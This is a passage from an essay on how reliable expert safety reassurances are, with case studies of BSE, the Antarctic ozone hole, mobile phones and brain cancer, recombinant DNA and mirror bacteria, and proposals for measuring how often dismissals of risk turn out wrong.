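Astronomers have since found nearly all the asteroids of that size that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit us. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of such an impact at 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, and below 1 in 150 million for the next one. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the astronomers' survey contains a serious mistake. We then go back to the long-run average, which comes from separate evidence such as craters. The risk for the next century becomes

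0.99 × (1 in 150 million) + 0.01 × (1 in 1.5 million),

or about 1 in 75 million. A 1% chance of argument failure only doubles the estimate, because we have good evidence for what to believe if the argument fails. For a new technology with a short record and no known mechanism, we have nothing similar to fall back on.

### How to measure the failure rate

Researchers could measure how often these arguments fail by having independent teams check many old safety assessments. By the rule of three, the teams would need to check about 3,000 and find no serious flaws to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. If they found flaws, they would need to record how many changed the conclusion, since a wrong figure in a footnote matters much less than Kelvin's missing source of heat.

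Ord and colleagues suggest some easier checks for individual assessments. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with the accident record. Other groups can repeat the calculations, and an institution can pay one team to estimate the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. Using two teams this way might have exposed the gap in the Moon argument before Brookhaven relied on it.

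The probability of disaster when the safety argument is wrong, P(X | not A), is harder to measure. At least four of the collider arguments had gaps, and none of the gaps led to a disaster. From four harmless failures, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 6 chance of disaster the next time an argument fails, but that estimate is far too crude to use. Researchers could learn more by counting how often accidents followed failed safety arguments for dams, drugs and aircraft, where there have been many more such failures.

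## What happened to hazards dismissed for want of a mechanism

The gaps in the collider safety arguments did no harm, but some other expert reassurances failed badly. One of the best known was about British beef.

### BSE and the "remote" risk to people

In November 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. By February 1989 they had confirmed 2,888 cases. They thought cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals, and the government had already banned farmers from feeding cattle the remains of cattle or sheep.

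Officials realised early on that people might catch BSE. In a note from early 1988 that the European Environment Agency quotes, a senior agriculture official told colleagues that "we do not know" whether it could pass to humans. The government asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise. On 10 March 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, summarised its report to Parliament (Hansard, 1989). He said the risk to humans "appears remote", so it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". Later in the same answer he called the risk "very remote".

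The main argument was a comparison with scrapie, a related disease that British sheep had carried for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. This is a good base rate for scrapie, but BSE was a different disease. The working party thought BSE had probably reached cattle through feed containing infected sheep. If so, the infection had already moved to a new species and might have changed in the process. In 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, although no case of scrapie in a cat was known.

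The lack of human cases in 1989 was also weak evidence. Related diseases can take ten years or more to cause symptoms in people, and vets had known about BSE for just over two years, so anyone infected was very unlikely to have shown symptoms yet.

The working party warned that the implications would be serious if its assessment was wrong, and the government took some precautions. It destroyed cattle suspected of having BSE, kept their milk out of food, and arranged for doctors to watch for any change in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar human illness. In November 1989 it also banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food.

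In March 1996, after doctors monitoring CJD found a new form of it in ten unusually young patients, the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause. By February 2025, the new disease, variant CJD, had killed 178 people in the UK, including 55 probable cases not confirmed by examining the brain (National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit, 2025). A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had sincerely believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. People had cited the Southwood report, a provisional opinion, as if it were scientific certainty.

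"Remote" could mean that probably nobody would fall ill, or that any one person was very unlikely to. About 57 million people lived in the UK in 1989, so the 178 deaths were roughly one per 320,000 people. An individual's risk was therefore near zero, even though the claim that BSE would have no implications for human health was wrong. But the offal ban probably prevented some deaths, so we can't infer from the toll how large the risk would have been without it.

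### The ozone hole

The Southwood working party considered the route by which BSE reached people but thought it unlikely. Scientists had correctly described one way the ozone layer could be harmed, but another that nobody had thought of did much more damage.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

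Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of these reactions, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. But scientists expected most of the chlorine to end up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't react with ozone. They also expected the losses to be greatest about 40 kilometres up, where there is relatively little ozone.

The forecasts were therefore mild. *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) reports that a 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy 5–9% of the world's ozone in 100 years if their use kept growing. Three years after that evaluation, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had already fallen considerably. The drop in October was about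 30%. The paper also pointed out that earlier forecasts often came from models of the air at 30° north, and that people had accepted these results by default as estimates for the whole world.

One early explanation was that ozone-poor air had risen from below, but measurements showed that the air was sinking. Another was that an active Sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, but Antarctica had unusually low levels of them.

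The cause was a reaction on the surface of cloud particles. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, explains that thin clouds form high over Antarctica in the extreme cold of winter. On their particles, the two supposedly harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which start destroying ozone. Instruments measured about 100 times as much chlorine monoxide (ClO) as theories that left out the clouds had predicted.

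Some of the clues had been available for years. Captain Scott described one of these clouds in his diary in 1911, and satellites were observing them by 1982. In 1978 John Noxon reported a sharp drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles, which nobody could explain at the time. The drop came from the same chemistry, and Solomon thinks scientists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood it.

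The expectation of small changes also made the hole harder to see. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall that NASA's satellite software flagged very low ozone readings as unreliable. NASA's scientists noticed the flagged readings in 1984 and compared them with ground measurements from the South Pole. The ground measurements were about twice as high, probably because of an operator's mistake, so the scientists waited for more data. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked at NASA, dispute the popular story that NASA found the low readings only after the 1985 paper.

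Molina and Rowland's theory was correct but incomplete. Ozone about 40 kilometres up has since fallen by about 10%, as they and others predicted. The forecasts missed the Antarctic ozone hole because they left out a reaction, as the Castle Bravo designers had in their model of the bomb. Checking the known chemistry more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

There was good reason to worry about CFCs even without foreseeing the cloud reactions, because the gases spread around the world, last for 50 years or more, and affect a complex system that people can't easily repair. Hansson thinks features close to these should make us take unknown dangers seriously. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions instead grew by 3% a year and severe ozone loss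 covered the entire globe by 2060. The real hole is slowly healing, though according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the atmosphere won't fully recover until after 2070.

### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Doubts that mobile phones cause brain cancer have held up better so far. In *Mobile phones are not linked to brain cancer*, Loughran and Karipidis (2024) say the worry arose because people hold phones against their heads and phones emit radio waves.

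Physicists replied that radio waves can't break chemical bonds. The physicist Robert Park made this argument in a cancer journal in 2001. Light and radio waves deliver their energy in packets called photons, and the energy of each is

*E* = *hf*,

where *f* is the frequency and *h* is Planck's constant. At 2 gigahertz, a typical phone frequency, a photon carries about 0.000008 electronvolts. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, more than 400,000 times as much. A stronger signal contains more photons, but each one is still far too weak. Even the ordinary jostling of molecules at body temperature involves energies about 3,000 times larger.

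This is a very strong argument against one mechanism, in which radio waves damage DNA directly, but it doesn't rule out other ways of causing cancer. Some hormones, for example, raise the risk by making cells divide more often. In their 2013 chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner note that radio waves had produced measurable responses in cells, though nobody knew whether these were harmful.

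In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic". The ASCO Post's *Mobile phones may not be linked to brain cancer* explains that the agency uses this category when it can't rule out a link. ARPANSA (2024), Australia's radiation protection agency, quotes Ken Karipidis as saying that the decision relied largely on limited evidence from studies of people. Hansen and Tickner thought the question was still open, partly because few studies had followed people who had used phones for more than ten years.

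Karipidis later led a review of 63 studies for the World Health Organization (WHO). Published in 2024, it found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. Phone users developed glioma, a type of brain tumour, at 1.01 times the rate of other people (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). Science Media Centre's *Mobile phones not linked to brain cancers, WHO-commissioned review finds* adds that brain cancer has not become more common in the last 20 years, although people use wireless technology far more. A second review, described in ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence* (2025), found no link with leukaemia, lymphoma, thyroid cancer or mouth cancer.

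These studies can't show on their own that the risk to an individual is near zero. About 0.6% of Americans develop cancer of the brain or nervous system at some point in their lives. If phones raised that by 13%, the top of the range for glioma, the extra risk would be about 1 in 1,300. To conclude that the extra risk is below 1 in 10,000, we also need the physicists' argument, or some other reason to think the true effect is much smaller than the top of that range.

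*Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024), from Microwave News, a newsletter that often criticises official reassurances about radiation, objects that many of the reviewers have close ties to a body that recommends exposure limits. Those ties are a reason to check the reviewers' work, but they don't show a mistake. A more serious challenge came in 2025, when Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed animal studies for the WHO and judged with high certainty that radio waves had increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. In the largest of these studies, the rats' whole bodies were exposed for about nine hours a day, so it is weak evidence about people who use phones. But if the result is right, some mechanism exists that the argument about chemical bonds doesn't cover.

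### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria, a species that lives in the human gut, might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

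The critics of this research therefore had a mechanism, but nobody knew whether it would work. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. They agreed that most experiments could resume if researchers took precautions that matched the estimated danger. For some experiments, they wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules the next year.

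Some biologists soon thought the rules went too far, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Evidence began to support these critics. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease agreed that such experiments could not turn the standard laboratory strain of bacteria into an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then led a direct test of the feared route of infection, using bacteria that carried DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice. The bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978.

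Berg and Maxine Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By the rule of three, a million safe experiments can't rule out a rate of about three disasters per million. The record also applies only to similar experiments, and researchers did many of the early ones under strict precautions.

So far as anyone can tell, the people who doubted the danger were right. But in 1974 they had mostly expert opinion to go on, and by 1979 they had tests. The pause and the early rules delayed some research, but they let biologists test the mechanism before the work became common.

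### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar question about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. These would resemble ordinary bacteria, except that their key molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones.

A few years ago, many biologists thought somebody should make mirror bacteria. MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria became one of the leading candidates.

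In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They were mainly concerned that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might not work properly against mirror bacteria. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes them as saying they could not "rule out a scenario" in which the bacteria spread through many ecosystems and killed a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

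The researchers changed their minds after dozens of experts from different fields spent months working out what mirror bacteria might do; no accident had occurred. Chemists and synthetic biologists know how to build molecules but may know much less about immune systems or ecology, so they can miss a danger until they ask someone who knows those fields. Before the experts had done this work, the lack of a known mechanism was little reassurance.

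The group has argued for a mechanism but hasn't demonstrated one, and "cannot rule out" is not an estimate of how probable the scenario is. It is hard to see how anyone could test the whole route without making the bacteria. In slides presented to the National Academies, the group recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria given current knowledge, and that researchers study the risks openly in ways that don't bring such bacteria closer to being made. The group thinks the benefits of mirror bacteria are limited, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without them. If that is right, giving them up would be sensible even if the chance of disaster were very small.

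During 2025 scientists debated the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester and at the US National Academies. They disagreed mainly about which earlier steps toward a mirror cell to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, defended continued research on them in a *Nature* commentary cited in the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025). The 2024 group also wants work on mirror molecules for medicines to continue, but it wants people to consider rules for the technologies that would lead to a living mirror cell. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China on prevention, because secrecy would be impractical and destabilising.

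The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the American workshop, which the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had asked the National Academies to hold. People who gave the warning organise meetings through this fund, so the number of meetings is poor evidence that the danger is real. But the debate does seem to have affected what scientists do. Those who gave the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

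### What was missing in each case

"No known mechanism" meant something different in each of these cases.

| Hazard | What people knew about a mechanism | Main reason for reassurance | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Experts considered infection through food and thought it unlikely | 200 years of scrapie in sheep | 178 deaths in the UK |
| Ozone hole | Scientists knew one route, but nobody had thought of the worse one | Models that left out the cloud reactions | Antarctic October ozone fell about 30% by 1985 |
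| Mobile phones | Physics excluded direct damage to DNA, but not every route | Photon energies, then studies of users | No link in the main reviews of human studies |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists had named a route, but nobody had tested it | Expert opinion, then experiments | No documented harm to public health |
| Mirror bacteria | Few people had looked for one before the 2024 warning | None in particular | Nobody has made any |

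People judged BSE and Antarctic ozone by evidence about something similar, using scrapie for BSE and air at 30° north for the air over Antarctica. For phones and recombinant DNA, researchers eventually studied the suspected hazard itself. This may be partly why the reassurances about those two have held up better, but such a pattern is easy to find in four cases when we already know how they turned out.

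The physicists' argument about phones is the closest to the case against atmospheric ignition, because both rely on well-tested laws about energy. But it excludes only mechanisms that need a single photon to break a bond, while the ignition argument covers any way of starting the fire. Before trusting a theory to rule out a catastrophe, we should therefore check whether it rules out the result or only one way of reaching it.

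### Counting dismissals that nobody remembers

We can't infer from two failures in four settled cases that experts who dismiss a hazard are wrong half the time, because BSE and the ozone hole are famous for the experts' mistakes. Suppose committees call 1,000 risks negligible and are wrong about 10 of them. If people write histories of eight of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, a reader will find eight failures and about ten successes, which is a failure rate of about 45% when the true rate is 1%.

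The opposite error is also possible, because some dismissed hazards may have done harm that nobody has noticed, especially if the harm was slow or looked like a common disease. Doctors noticed variant CJD partly because it was so unusual. If BSE had instead caused a few hundred extra heart attacks, they would probably have missed the increase.

The best-known attempt at counting is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, in which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. They classified about a third of the 88 as real risks and another third, including mobile phones, as unresolved.

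Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes alarms that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. So their figure of four false alarms in 88 cases isn't the rate at which alarms turn out to be false. It also doesn't measure how often a verdict of "negligible risk" is wrong, because all 88 cases were alarms. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they didn't count missed dangers in the same way.

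To find how often such dismissals were wrong, researchers would have to start from the verdicts rather than the outcomes. They could list every risk that certain official committees called "negligible", "remote" or "very low" between, say, 1970 and 2000, and draw a random sample. One team, without knowing what happened later, would record the reason for each verdict: nobody had looked for a mechanism, experts thought the proposed one unlikely, or well-tested theory excluded it. Another team would find out whether harm followed and how serious it was. The second team would also need to record any precautions taken, since a hazard that did no harm after a ban may still have been dangerous.

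Nobody seems to have followed a complete set of official verdicts of negligible risk to see how many failed. The closest study, published by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in 2017, followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Companies withdrew three of them for safety reasons, and 71 of the 222 had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public notice. Approving a drug means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks, so these aren't failed verdicts of negligible risk. But the study included the drugs that caused no trouble, which people usually leave out when they choose famous cases.

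To show that one type of reassuring verdict, such as an appeal to well-tested theory, fails less than 1% of the time, researchers would need a sample of about 300 such verdicts with no failures.

Researchers should also record how the committees treated the evidence. In *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025) examined four cases involving chemicals in food and asked whether regulators judge evidence of harm by different standards from evidence of safety. If a committee accepts weak studies that find no harm but rejects equally weak studies that find harm, its conclusion that there is "no evidence of a mechanism" may partly reflect this uneven treatment. Researchers could test this by removing the results from a set of old studies and asking new reviewers to grade the methods. They could then check whether the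 original committees had been harder on studies that found harm than on studies with similar grades that found none.
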